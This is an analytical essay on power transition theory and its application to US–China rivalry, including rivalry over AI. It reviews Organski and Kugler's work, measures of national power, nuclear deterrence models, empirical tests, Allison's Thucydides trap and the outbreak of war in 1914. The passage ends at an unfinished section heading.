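# Power transition theory and the risk of war in a US–China AI race

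## What does power transition theory say, and how is a shift in power supposed to cause war?

Power transition theory tries to explain why the largest wars between states happen. It holds that such a war is most likely when a state unhappy with the international order grows until it roughly equals or passes the strongest state, and that peace is safest when the strongest state is far ahead of all others. Writers now apply the theory mostly to China and the United States. It is relevant to their competition over artificial intelligence because the technology could change how fast each country grows.

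The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out the theory in his 1958 textbook, *World Politics*. He expected China to become a very great power, but Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. Organski and his student Jacek Kugler later wrote *The War Ledger* (1980), which turned the textbook's argument into hypotheses and tested them against data on past wars. It also contains the best-known statement of the theory, which is that war is more likely when capabilities are spread evenly between rival groups of states, and that the attacker will probably come from a small set of strong, dissatisfied countries. Reference works often mistakenly credit that passage to the 1958 book.

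### The pyramid of states

Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid. The dominant power, which is the strongest state and the main author of the rules, is at the top, followed by the other great powers, middle powers whose weight is mostly regional, and small states. Organski's encyclopedia entry *Power Transition* defines an international order as a fairly settled system of relationships, with recognised leaders, a recognised distribution of power and wealth, and recognised rules of trade, diplomacy and war. Britain once headed the leading order, and the United States heads it now. A rival order can exist alongside it, as the Soviet one did.

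Most great powers have little reason to attack this arrangement, because they already benefit from it and would put those benefits at risk by fighting. *Power Transitions* (Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, 2000), a later restatement of the theory, describes the great powers as potential rivals of the dominant state that nonetheless help it run the system and decide who gets what.

A latecomer, a country that industrialises after others have written the rules of the international order, finds the benefits already shared out. Its leaders may conclude that the order gives their country less than its strength should earn, a belief that power transition theorists call dissatisfaction. A challenger is a great power that grew strong after the order was founded and wants a larger place in it. A latecomer does not have to become hostile. The United States, for example, took over world leadership from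 Britain while remaining inside the British-led order.

A rising state can also resent an order without trying to overturn it, and Rauch, in an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, argues that the theory should distinguish the two. Rauch adds a variable for the rising state's willingness to commit itself to change, which increases the kinds of transition from two (peaceful and violent) to four. Rauch also objects that theorists let the rising state's attitude vary but define the dominant power as content. Both amendments seem right, but they make the theory harder to use because an analyst must judge the intentions of both states as well as their size.

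The theory's main rival is the older balance of power theory, which holds that rough equality keeps the peace because no state can count on an easy victory and because others will band together against any state that grows too strong. Organski thought this might fit monarchical Europe before about 1750, when many states were of similar strength, gained power mostly through diplomacy, alliances and conquest, and changed partners freely. Industrialisation ended those conditions by letting a country multiply its power from within, a gain too large for others to offset by changing alliances. Economic and military ties also bound states to one international order or another, so changing sides meant upheaval at home.

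His main evidence was that Europe avoided a general war from 1815 to 1914, when Britain was far ahead, while the great wars came when challengers were closest to catching up. The pattern is suggestive, but one century under one leader is not enough to separate the effect of British preponderance (a large lead over every rival) from the effects of other conditions particular to the period.

### From growth at home to war abroad

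Organski first used "transition" to mean a country's change from an agricultural society to an industrial one, which he divided into three stages. The word later came to mean one state overtaking another.

A country in the stage of potential power has an economy based mostly on subsistence farming, an inefficient government, and largely unorganised people and resources. It is weak, but if its population is large, other countries may treat it with some respect because of what it could become. Organski's example was India. In the stage of transitional growth, output and population rise quickly, the bureaucracy expands, the central government gains control over more of national life, and nationalism is often strong. When he wrote the encyclopedia entry, Organski placed the Soviet Union near the end of this stage. In the stage of power maturity, which the United States and western Europe had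 reached, a country keeps getting richer, but more slowly.

If every country had gone through these stages together, their ranking might not have changed much. Instead, industry spread from England over two centuries, and one country after another grew rapidly while growth in the countries ahead was slowing to a steady pace. Because power is relative, a mature state can lose ground even while it is still growing. How much a country's rapid growth upsets the existing order depends on the speed of that growth and the country's size, which is why China's industrialisation matters more than Belgium's.

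If a fast-growing challenger is big enough, it reaches parity, or rough equality of power with the dominant state. Later tests of the theory count parity as starting when the challenger has 80% of the dominant state's power. Overtaking happens when the challenger becomes more powerful than the dominant state.

Near parity, the challenger asks for revisions to the international order, and demands that others could once ignore carry more weight because it might now win a war over them. The dominant state and its allies fear the challenger's growth. That fear alone can tempt them to start a preventive war while they are still ahead, but Organski gave the main role to the challenger. In his account, challengers first seek a larger share peacefully and turn to war when that fails. The dominant state can avoid a major war by conceding enough to satisfy the challenger. Organski at first believed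 that challengers attacked shortly before they caught up, but he and Kugler later concluded from their data that challengers attacked after overtaking the dominant state.

Organski thought the theory applied from about 1750 until perhaps 2050, by which time industrialisation would have reached the whole world and no latecomers would be left to grow rapidly. He allowed that automation might give mature countries "a further burst of power" and let them hold their lead for longer, although he expected it to destroy the nation-state in the end.

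### How researchers measure power

Judging whether a challenger has reached 80% of the dominant country's power requires a measure of power. Organski proposed gross national product, the total value of what a country's people produce, and the early tests relied on it. The reasoning was that a government that feels threatened can turn civilian output into weapons, so weapons don't need to be counted separately.

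Output shows what a country has, though, and not how much of it the government can put to use. North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam and mobilised its people far better. Kugler and his colleagues therefore added a third term, and the formula in the later literature is, in its simplest form:

**Power = population × output per person × political capacity**

The product of the first two terms is gross domestic product (GDP). Political capacity is a government's ability to extract resources from its society and use them for public goals. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing the taxes a government collects with those expected from a country with a similar economy. Fisunoglu and Kang (2023), in *Relative political capacity*, give such estimates for 168 countries from 1960 to 2018. The TransResearch Consortium's *Political performance measures* now includes two further measures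 alongside extraction. Reach is the capacity to mobilise the population, and allocation compares how a government divides its revenue among competing priorities with the division that would best promote growth.

An invented example shows how much the third term, political capacity, can matter. Suppose the dominant state has 300 million people who each produce $60,000 a year, and the challenger has 1.2 billion who each produce $12,000. Their outputs are $18 trillion and $14.4 trillion, so the challenger has 80% of the dominant state's output. Each output is then multiplied by political capacity, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is 0.5 in the dominant state and 0.4 in the challenger, the ratio drops to 64% and parity is some way off. If the challenger scores 0.6, the ratio is 96%. Tammen and colleagues note that population changes most slowly of the three terms and political capacity fastest,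 so good or bad government can change a country's position within years, while births and deaths would take generations.

Whether and when China overtakes the United States depends largely on how power is measured, so anyone who uses the theory to date a period of danger has to defend a measure first. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) compared several in *Assessing the Power of Nations*. The most widely used index in the field, which gives equal weight to six military, demographic and economic indicators, shows China passing the United States in 1995, a result they reject as plainly wrong. GDP adjusted for price differences between countries puts the overtaking at around 2015, while unadjusted GDP showed no overtaking. They also warn that the relative measure of political capacity works for countries at similar levels of income, such as Britain and Germany, but misleads for a pair like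 the United States and China. They replace it with an absolute measure, which combines how close a government comes to raising the most tax it feasibly could with a component based on life expectancy. GDP weighted by this measure shows China approaching parity in about 2019, partly because the American score for political capacity fell after 2010.

### Do nuclear weapons change the argument?

The original theory was based only on wars fought before two hostile great powers could destroy each other within hours. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) tried to extend the theory to nuclear powers. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by threatening to make the attack too costly. They divided the challenger's rise into five stages.

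| Stage | Balance of power | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dominant state preponderant | The challenger yields to its demands |
| 2 | Dominant state superior | Stable: the challenger would resist demands but does not attack |
| 3 | Parity | Mutual deterrence or war; either side may start it and both would resist |
| 4 | Challenger superior | Unstable: the challenger sooner or later makes its move, and the declining state may resist |
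| 5 | Challenger preponderant | The formerly dominant state yields |

Kugler and Zagare tentatively defined preponderance, superiority and parity between nuclear powers by what a war would do. A preponderant state has little to fear from retaliation, a superior state would prevail but suffer heavy losses, and at parity each side can destroy the other. Stages 2 and 4 have the same modest gap in power, but stage 4 is dangerous because the superior state is then the challenger, which dislikes the order that the dominant state built. Kugler and Zagare accept that stage 2 could be as dangerous as stage 4 if the dominant state were also dissatisfied, which Rauch thinks possible.

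They base their case against nuclear parity on a small game. Each state either leaves the status quo alone or challenges it, and ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the dominant state's ranking.

| | Challenger holds back | Challenger challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant state holds back** | 3, 3 (status quo) | 1, 4 (challenger wins) |
| **Dominant state challenges** | 4, 1 (dominant state wins) | 2, 2 (war) |

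Two governments that judge each other accurately will keep the peace here. Each would like to win outright, but each knows the other would rather fight (2) than give in (1), so a challenge would lead to war, which is worse for both than the status quo. In the model, a challenger's leader who is drawn to risk overrates his own strength. He believes that the dominant state is weaker and would rather give in than fight, so he challenges it, expecting to win easily. The dominant state in fact prefers to fight, and they end up in a war that neither side would have chosen with an accurate view of the other. Kugler and Zagare do not think this combination is common, since it requires a transition, a dissatisfied and risk-taking leader, and an opponent who will not back down. By their count, transition periods took up less than 5% of the preceding hundred years.

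Defenders of mutual assured destruction focus on the destructiveness of war rather than the balance of gains. Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that atomic retaliation would make a war not worth winning. Intriligator and Brito later formalised the idea, and Kugler and Zagare summarise their argument fairly. Each side has some level of damage it will not accept. Once each can inflict more than that on the other, neither attacks, and larger arsenals only make the peace firmer. This view is still orthodox. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says deterrence holds as long as both sides know they could absorb a first strike and respond with a devastating second strike.

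The disagreement is about how the table ranks war and giving in. Kugler and Zagare assume that a state at parity prefers war to giving in. Someone who believes that mutual destruction deters war would reverse that ranking for almost any dispute between nuclear powers, and would add that a scale from 1 to 4 doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. A state that is 90% sure its opponent will back down may still hold back if the other 10% is the chance of its own destruction.

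Kugler and Zagare reply that if only mutual destruction keeps the peace, the years before it existed should have been dangerous. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had the advantage, and the Soviet Union did not attack China during their split. They attribute this peace to the stability of stages 1 and 2. Their argument is sound for the United States but weaker for the Soviet Union, because they also say that the Soviet Union was not a satisfied power, and in their model a dissatisfied state with a preponderance of power imposes its will. The decades of superpower parity that followed do not settle the matter either, because that parity was in warheads, not national power. In the figures that Fisunoglu and colleagues give from 1980 onwards, Soviet output never came near American output. The Cold War did not produce a dissatisfied challenger with both a secure nuclear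 arsenal and an economy to match the dominant state's.

Even if the orthodox view is right about nuclear war, it may not apply to conventional war. Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* interprets the conflicts of 2025 as states using nuclear deterrence as cover for conventional aggression, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) derives a similar result from a formal model. When one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, conventional war becomes much less likely because both sides fear it would lead to nuclear war. Secure arsenals reduce that fear, which removes some of the restraint on conventional war between a challenger and a dominant state.

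## Does the historical record show that power transitions lead to war?

Great powers have fought each other more often when one was overtaking the other than when their ranking stayed the same. But the evidence comes from very few separate wars, and most tests have left out dissatisfaction, which is as important to the theory as power.

### The test in *The War Ledger*

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler tested power transition theory against balance of power theory and collective security, a theory that shaped the peace settlement after the First World War. Supporters of collective security wanted all states to unite against any aggressor. Like power transition theorists, they thought it dangerous for opposing sides to be evenly matched, but they relied on alliances to prevent this.

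The test used pairs of great powers over about a century. The data later released as *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (1986) cover most of that period. The test classified each pair in each period by whether one state was preponderant or the two were at parity, whether one overtook the other, and whether they went to war. The main result concerns the "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for first place.

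| Balance of power within the pair | Cases | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 4 | 0 |
| Parity without overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five cases of war came with an overtaking, but half of the overtakings passed peacefully. Organski and Kugler therefore concluded that an overtaking is necessary for war between contenders but not sufficient.

If overtaking made no difference and the 5 wars fell at random among the 20 cases, all 5 would be overtakings, as they are in this table, about 1.6% of the time (252 of the 15,504 ways to choose 5 cases from 20). But that figure mixes the effect of overtaking with the effect of parity, because some of the peaceful cases were cases of preponderance. Comparing the 10 overtakings with only the 6 other cases of parity raises the probability to about 5.8% (252 of 4,368), just above the 5% limit that social scientists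 usually apply.

The claim that war requires one power to overtake another has weaker support. If the true risk of war without an overtaking were one in ten, there would still be about a 35% chance of seeing no wars in ten such cases.

These calculations also wrongly treat the cases as independent. In the review forum *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Jack Levy lists the wars in Organski and Kugler's analysis as the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. The analysis counts five events from these four wars, so it must count at least one war more than once. This can happen with a world war because a state that fights two rivals at once adds two warring pairs to the table. The overtakings overlap as well, since one fast-growing country can pass two others in the same period. The true probability of getting this result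 by chance is therefore probably higher than 1.6% or 5.8%, but estimating how much higher would require a model of how the cases depend on each other.

### Later tests

Organski and Kugler found no significant relationship when they widened the test from contenders to all major powers. In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's procedure and repeated the analysis with a different power index and design. They divided 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most about twenty years long, and classed two states as equal if their shares of power differed by no more than 20%. Their later article, *Escalation to world war* (1992), gives the counts.

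| Balance of power within the pair | All major powers: pairs at war | Three or four strongest: pairs at war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Overtaking | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Among all major powers, pairs in which one state overtook the other went to war about twice as often as other pairs, and among the strongest powers about three times as often. This is better evidence than the original table because it covers more cases and a longer period, but here too one general war can add many warring pairs to the count.

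Pairs of equally powerful states in which neither overtook the other fought about as often as unequal pairs, and in *The War Ledger* neither kind of pair fought at all. There are few cases, but they give little reason to think that danger begins when a challenger reaches 80% of the dominant state's power. A challenger that nearly catches up and then stalls may be no more dangerous than one that is far behind.

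The wider count also contradicts the claim that overtaking is necessary for war. In 21 of the 33 pairs that fought, neither state overtook the other. Levy rejects the claim for great-power wars in general, but points out that a factor can make war much more likely without being necessary or sufficient. Houweling and Siccama's results support that weaker claim.

Houweling and Siccama tried to rescue the stronger claim by asking whether each top-ranking state was in a transition with any other state, and whether it fought a war. Of the 20 entries with a transition, 14 had a war, compared with 2 of the 8 without. The two states that fought without being in a transition were Britain in the Crimean War and the United States in the Second World War. Both fought opponents that were in one, so Houweling and Siccama suggested that only transition states fight. But 20 of the 28 entries had transitions,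 so we would expect to find one somewhere before most wars.

One of their coding rules also favored the theory. When a state became a major power, they counted it as overtaking every existing major power that it outscored. China joined the major powers in 1950, the year its troops fought American and British forces in Korea, and all three countries appear among the states that had both a transition and a war. That case has little to do with rapid industrial growth, the mechanism Organski proposed.

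The political scientist Charles Doran proposed a rival theory that fits the same data at least as well. He argued that states become prone to war at turning points in their own relative power, such as when a long rise starts to slow. Among the strongest powers, all 11 cases of war followed such a turning point, and none of the 16 cases without one ended in war. The comparison is inexact because Doran's theory predicts whether a state will fight any major power, while Organski's predicts whether two particular states will fight each other. Still, growth and decline may affect the risk of war for reasons other than one state overtaking another.

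De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, asked whether Houweling and Siccama's stronger results came from a better method or just from a different index and list of great powers. They repeated the analysis with GDP and with the widely used six-indicator index, and varied the list of powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended heavily on the measure and the cases, which is a good reason to distrust any single test.

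According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars still have no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and skirmishes as well as wars. The article notes that studies of relative power often leave out how a country's strength declines with distance from home. This could matter a great deal for a country like the United States, which may be stronger than a rival worldwide but only equal to it near the rival's coast.

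### When in the transition does war come?

Researchers also disagree about whether the challenger attacks before or after it overtakes the dominant state. Organski originally argued that it attacks shortly before, based on a handful of cases from the 1930s. The 1980 data suggested that war came after the overtaking, but in 1983 the political scientist William Thompson concluded that it came before. Tammen and colleagues, who support the theory, wrote in 2000 that overtakings create the preconditions for conflict. A few pages later, they reported that the most recent research found that the probability of war rose before the overtaking and fell afterwards. Levy says researchers generally agree that war comes after parity begins, but that the question is otherwise unresolved.

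Houweling and Siccama's design cannot settle whether power transitions lead to war. They recorded only whether a war and an overtaking fell in the same period of roughly twenty years, and they had figures for power only every five years. They called the design "rather primitive" and noted that researchers have no general theory of how long a state should take to respond to a change in rank.

A war that starts before the challenger catches up needs a different explanation from one that starts after it pulls ahead. A challenger that attacks before it catches up will probably lose, and Organski thought such an attack foolish. If it waits until it is ahead, it has better odds of winning, but it can also bargain from a stronger position and may not need to fight.

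In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) judged the whole power transition research programme by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a programme progressive if its revisions lead to new testable predictions and degenerating if they only explain away failures. They found the programme progressive on the whole, but saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when power transition wars start, who starts them and what causes them. That seems fair, because the statistical link between power transitions and war has survived several tests, but researchers have made less progress in explaining it.

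### Are transitions rare, peaceful and mostly European?

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject most of the theory's account of history. They find that no state has managed for long to arrange the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. In their view, power transitions are very rare, seldom come from unequal economic growth and have mostly been peaceful. They also argue that transitions result from wars more often than they cause them, and that when rising and dominant states did fight, neither side was mainly trying to change or defend the international order.

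Supporters can accept that transitions are rare, since the theory is about rare wars. The number of transitions also depends on how they are defined. Houweling and Siccama counted 26 because they included any major power that passed another. Steve Chan, whose critical book is the subject of the 2020 forum, recognises only one clear case, the American overtaking of Britain. Levy adds England's replacement of the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, which involved several wars, and France's replacement of Spain by 1648. But both happened before 1750, when Organski thought his theory began to apply.

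Tadeusz Kugler responds to the peaceful cases in the same forum, saying that early power transition work never claimed that transitions cause war, only that a major war is most likely during one. This claim is easier to defend, but it is weaker than the one in *The War Ledger*, which treated overtaking as a necessary condition for major war.

The best answer to the objection that wars cause power transitions, rather than the reverse, is a finding that Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor. Defeated countries made up their losses in less than two decades, and all the combatants ended up about where they would have been without the war. If that is right, wars do not produce lasting changes in rank. But the finding cannot hold for a state that a war destroys, such as Austria-Hungary in the First World War, and two decades is long enough for a temporary change in rank to have serious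 consequences.

Xinru Ma and David Kang argue in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that scholars have come to expect transitions to cause war everywhere because they have studied mostly modern European cases. They reviewed articles in leading journals and found that the rivalry between Britain and Germany was the most studied case, that nearly all the cases were European and came after the 1820s, and that no article examined an East Asian case from before the late nineteenth century. Geography partly supports their concern. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review of four books on transitions, notes that Europe's great powers were close neighbours with few natural barriers between them. The United States and China face each other mainly at sea, where defence is easier and a defeat means losing ships instead of territory.

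Douglas Lemke gave the main reply by extending the theory to regions. In his version, each region has its own dominant state and challengers within the worldwide pyramid. DiCicco and Levy single this out as a progressive change because it led to new predictions. Lemke's version answers the complaint about geography better than the complaint about period, because it does not add the earlier East Asian cases that Ma and Kang want scholars to study.

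Lemke's extension could also justify including the Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, whose inclusion Chan and Levy both question. None of the four countries was trying to challenge Britain or the worldwide order, so the wars do not fit the theory in its original form. They fit better as struggles for dominance in Europe and in East Asia. But Levy doubts that continental land powers create the kind of order that Britain and the United States did, with rules and benefits for others. If they don't, there is no regional order for a challenger to be dissatisfied with. Without these two wars, the original test rests on the two world wars, and scholars also dispute whether Germany was fighting Britain for world leadership in either of them.

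### Dissatisfaction and the peaceful American overtaking of Britain

The theory predicts war only when the challenger is dissatisfied, but neither table above includes a measure of dissatisfaction. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Lemke and Werner found the theory's logic compelling but thought it inadequately conceptualized and measured how states judge the existing order.

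Researchers have since tried several indicators of satisfaction. One is the similarity between a state's alliances and those of the dominant power, on the assumption that satisfied states choose the same allies. Another is how much a state pays to borrow. Both are indirect, since a government may choose its allies out of fear of a neighbour, and lenders care more about repayment than about world order. Levy reports that every attempt has met substantial objections and that no consensus has emerged. Among the theory's defenders in the forum, J. Patrick Rhamey accepts that the measurement problem is still open, while Tadeusz Kugler argues that critics rely too much on early work and overlook later progress.

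Sample (2018), in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction*, made one of the more promising attempts to explain why growth should make some states content and others resentful, which she argued theorists had never done. She proposed that greater power makes conflict more likely, but greater wealth makes a state more satisfied with the order in which it got rich. Between two particular states, she argued, a dispute over territory creates the strongest dissatisfaction. She found strong support for this in data from 1950 to 2001 on politically relevant pairs of states, which are usually neighbours or include a great power. Those years contain no world war, so her evidence is mostly about smaller conflicts than the ones Organski wanted to explain.

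The American overtaking of Britain shows why the measure matters. By Tammen and colleagues' figures, American output passed Britain's between 1875 and 1880, and no war followed. Chan counts this against the theory. Levy does not, because the United States was plausibly satisfied with the British-led liberal order and only wanted a bigger share of its benefits. Tammen and colleagues attribute this satisfaction to British leadership, similar institutions, American distance from European affairs and the profits that British investors made in America. They add that Britain understood the Americans' attitude and so worried less about their growth.

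American satisfaction with the international order was less obvious at the time. The two countries came close to war in 1861, when a Union warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys, and they clashed again in 1895–96 over Venezuela's border with British Guiana. By then Germany was a greater threat to Britain, so Britain had reason to make concessions whether or not the Americans were satisfied. It is also hard to tell a satisfied state that wants a bigger share from a challenger that wants a larger place in the order.

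Public statements are not a reliable guide either. The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that Britain tolerated American expansion after the Napoleonic Wars because President James Monroe justified it by appealing to law and free trade. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* points out that Monroe used expansionist language at home. Britain was in a recession and facing protests, and its leaders may have chosen to believe his milder statements because they wanted peace.

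Satisfaction can explain the Anglo-American case only if an observer could have identified it before knowing the outcome. If historians infer satisfaction from peace and dissatisfaction from war, no transition can count against the theory. The same problem affects the 14 overtaking pairs in Houweling and Siccama's count that did not fight, because calling those challengers satisfied afterwards would not test the theory. To test it fairly, researchers would have to choose the signs of dissatisfaction first, apply them to the United States in 1895 as strictly as to Germany in 1914, and count the Anglo-American case against the theory if the United States turned out to be dissatisfied.

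## Is this the "Thucydides trap", and which side would start the war?

The Thucydides trap is a popular idea related to power transition theory but distinct from it. Both hold that war becomes more likely when a rising power closes in on the leading one, but the trap leaves out the rising power's dissatisfaction and takes no position on which side attacks. Power transition theorists mostly expect the challenger to attack. Other scholars expect the declining state to attack, and the outbreak of war in 1914 supports them fairly well.

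### Allison's sixteen cases

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison named the trap after Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and "the fear that this instilled in Sparta". In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison argued that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, the strain is severe enough that even an ordinary dispute can set off a large war.

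The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which sets out Graham Allison's evidence, lists sixteen rivalries between a rising power and a ruling one since the late fifteenth century. Twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, America's overtaking of Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe after 1990.

Allison found war in twelve of sixteen cases, or 75%, but this figure cannot show that a rival's rise makes war more likely. He counted only rivalries with a rising power, so unlike Houweling and Siccama, he has no comparison group. Some of his cases also last so long that a war was likely at some point whatever the balance of power. His Habsburg-Ottoman case includes wars from 1526 to 1699, and his French-British case includes four wars between 1689 and 1763.

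According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team chose its cases from standard histories, using *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They counted any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year as a war, which includes conflicts far smaller than the general wars Organski wanted to explain. They had no numerical test of "rising" like the 80% rule for parity. They argue that selection bias is not a problem because they looked for every case since 1500 instead of taking a sample. But that argument holds only if the histories identify rising powers independently of whether war followed. Historians write more about rivalries that ended in war, so a search of their books will tend to miss peaceful ones.

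### How the trap differs from power transition theory

| | Power transition theory (original form) | Thucydides trap |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Industrial age, from about 1750 | Since about 1500 |
| States | Dominant power and its strongest challengers | Any major ruling and rising powers, in a region or in a domain such as the sea |
| Source of the shift | Mostly growth at home | Any rapid change in relative power |
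| Dissatisfaction | Needed for war | Not a variable |
| What they fight over | Who sets the rules of the order | Not specified |
| Who attacks | Mainly the challenger | Either side |

These differences change which wars count as evidence. Allison counts revolutionary France as a rising power, although his case file describes the French economy of the time as backward. France's mass army and radical politics alarmed Britain, but Organski's measure of power would not have captured either. Russia before the Crimean War is a similar case. By 1853 its army was larger than the British and French armies combined, but the war showed that Russia was much weaker than its rivals had feared.

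The two accounts also emphasise different emotions. Thucydides wrote about an established power's fear, while Organski focused on the challenger's resentment. Allison's cases include fear on both sides. In 1630, for example, Gustavus Adolphus, king of a fast-rising Sweden, attacked the Habsburgs in Germany because he believed they meant to contain his country.

Power transition theory is easier to disprove than Allison's thesis. A satisfied challenger that attacked the dominant power would contradict it, and so would a series of general wars in which no challenger overtook the dominant power. Allison's thesis fits both war and peace, since the Belfer Center credits the four peaceful outcomes to "imaginative statecraft". To test his thesis fairly, researchers would need to check whether rivalries with a rising power end in war more often than similar rivalries without one.

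### Could the idea fulfil itself?

Steve Chan's book criticises both ideas. He objects that Allison relies on a single cause and has no clear rule for choosing cases. Allison leaves out the Opium War between Britain and China, for example, although China still had the world's largest economy in the early nineteenth century. Chan also thinks the Greek analogy fits badly. Sparta, the ruling power, was a farming oligarchy with a strong army, while the United States looks more like Athens, a trading democracy with a strong navy.

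Chan's most serious worry is that the idea could fulfil itself. Leaders who expect a power transition to bring war may treat the other country as an enemy and so make war more likely, even if no transition is under way. In the forum by DiCicco and colleagues, Ayşe Zarakol supports him with an example from the sixteenth-century Safavid and Mughal empires, where astrologers connected the meeting of Jupiter and Saturn with the arrival of great rulers. Rulers and subjects believed in this connection, and their belief helped decide who could claim a throne.

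Another reviewer, Yuan-kang Wang, replies that Chan merges two theories. Chan criticizes the trap as a theory that rising states cause wars, but it doesn't specify which side starts them, and Allison's cases include wars begun by each side. Wang thinks the trap is closer to Robert Gilpin's theory of hegemonic war (1981). In Gilpin's account, uneven growth leaves a state's prestige, territory and influence over the rules out of line with its power. The rivals gather allies into two blocs, and a crisis or an accident can then start a war.

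Chan accepts that the two theories differ, and says their most important similarity is the warning that parity raises the danger of war. Such a warning could help bring about the war it predicts, but Wang argues that it can also make leaders careful. Chan grants this, but thinks the sensational packaging of Allison's work overshadows its cautions.

Xi Jinping has used the phrase "Thucydides trap" since at least 2014. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, he asked Donald Trump whether their countries could overcome the trap and create "a new paradigm of major-country relations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Trump replied in a post that Xi had "very elegantly" described the United States as perhaps a declining nation, and that this description was correct for the years under Joe Biden (quoted in Davis, *Trump blames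 Biden for US 'declining' after Xi comments on 'Thucydides Trap'*, 2026).

In Washington that September, Xi said that the trap "can be overcome". In *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (2026), Gerui Wang called this perhaps the most consequential sentence of the visit. But Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, wrote in a post carried by the news site Drudge Retort under *Xi Jinping Lays Out the New Rules for Trump* (2026) that Xi uses the phrase "Thucydides trap" to mean that China is rising and the United States declining.

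Xi presented the trap as a reason for cooperation, which supports Yuan-kang Wang's view. But the phrase also describes China as the rising power and the United States as the established one, and both Trump and McFaul took it as a claim that America is declining. Encouraging that belief is risky if states tend to fight when they expect to get weaker. So far there is no sign that the phrase itself has changed either government's policy.

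### Who attacks?

A rising challenger has good reason to wait until it is stronger, while the state losing relative power has a reason to act soon. If Organski is right that the challenger attacks, it does so despite this incentive to wait.

Jack Levy developed this point in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). A state fights a preventive war because it expects to grow weaker and would rather fight now than face a worse war or a worse bargain later. A pre-emptive war, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems imminent. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) makes the stronger claim that major wars are typically started by a dominant military power that fears deep and lasting decline.

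Michael Beckley's *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) argues that rising states whose growth has stalled often become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad. After a long boom, their leaders have large ambitions and expectations to meet, but can no longer count on having the time to meet them.

Levy, Copeland and Beckley disagree about whether the dominant state or the challenger attacks more than about why it does. A dominant state in decline and a challenger that has peaked both expect their prospects to get worse. This fits Charles Doran's finding that states became prone to war at turning points in their own relative power.

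In the forum, however, J. Patrick Rhamey cites a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke as evidence that challengers start wars after a transition more often than dominant states start them to prevent one. Levy treats attack by the challenger and preventive war by the declining state as two separate routes to war. Chan adds that emotion may matter on either route. He draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. This could explain why a declining state's leaders would gamble on war.

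Kim and Morrow modelled the choices of both sides in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it is less satisfied with the status quo, expects smaller losses from war and is more tolerant of risk. Equality in capabilities has no special effect, so a predictable shift affects the rising state's demands in the same way whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the declining state's capabilities.

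Kim and Morrow also doubt that resentment can build up for decades and then cause an enormous war. A rising state should press for changes whenever it expects to gain by doing so, and other states should give way little by little as it grows. No state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They conclude that very large wars begin as small ones that other powers join. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, and the Second World War in Europe with Germany's attack on Poland. A power transition may start a war, but the war spreads only if alliances and connected disputes draw in the other great powers.

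### Germany in 1914

Germany before the First World War is the standard example of a challenger, and Allison presents the war mainly as a struggle between Germany and Britain. Levy, in the forum by DiCicco and colleagues, thinks this is the wrong pair. The naval race between the two countries was largely over by 1911–12, their relations had improved, and Germany's leaders worried more about Russia.

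Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could use its full strength. As Russia grew stronger, that plan would stop working, and Germany would face a long two-front war against Russia and its ally France. German leaders therefore had a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war a few years later. Although Germany was a challenger to Britain, its expected decline relative to Russia does more to explain its choices.

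This supports Levy and Copeland over Organski. Beckley's explanation fits less closely, because the German economy was still growing and Germany's fear came from a neighbour's rise. Kim and Morrow's account of how wars spread also fits well, since the war began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia and alliances turned it into a general war. Britain had long opposed any state that might dominate the Continent, because such a state could use Europe's resources to challenge Britain worldwide.

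Russia's behaviour is harder to explain. If its position was improving over time, it should have made concessions and waited. Levy notes that Russia was relatively uncompromising before the war, and suggests that a rising state may take a hard line to protect its reputation and its alliances.

### Why a rising state cannot simply buy peace

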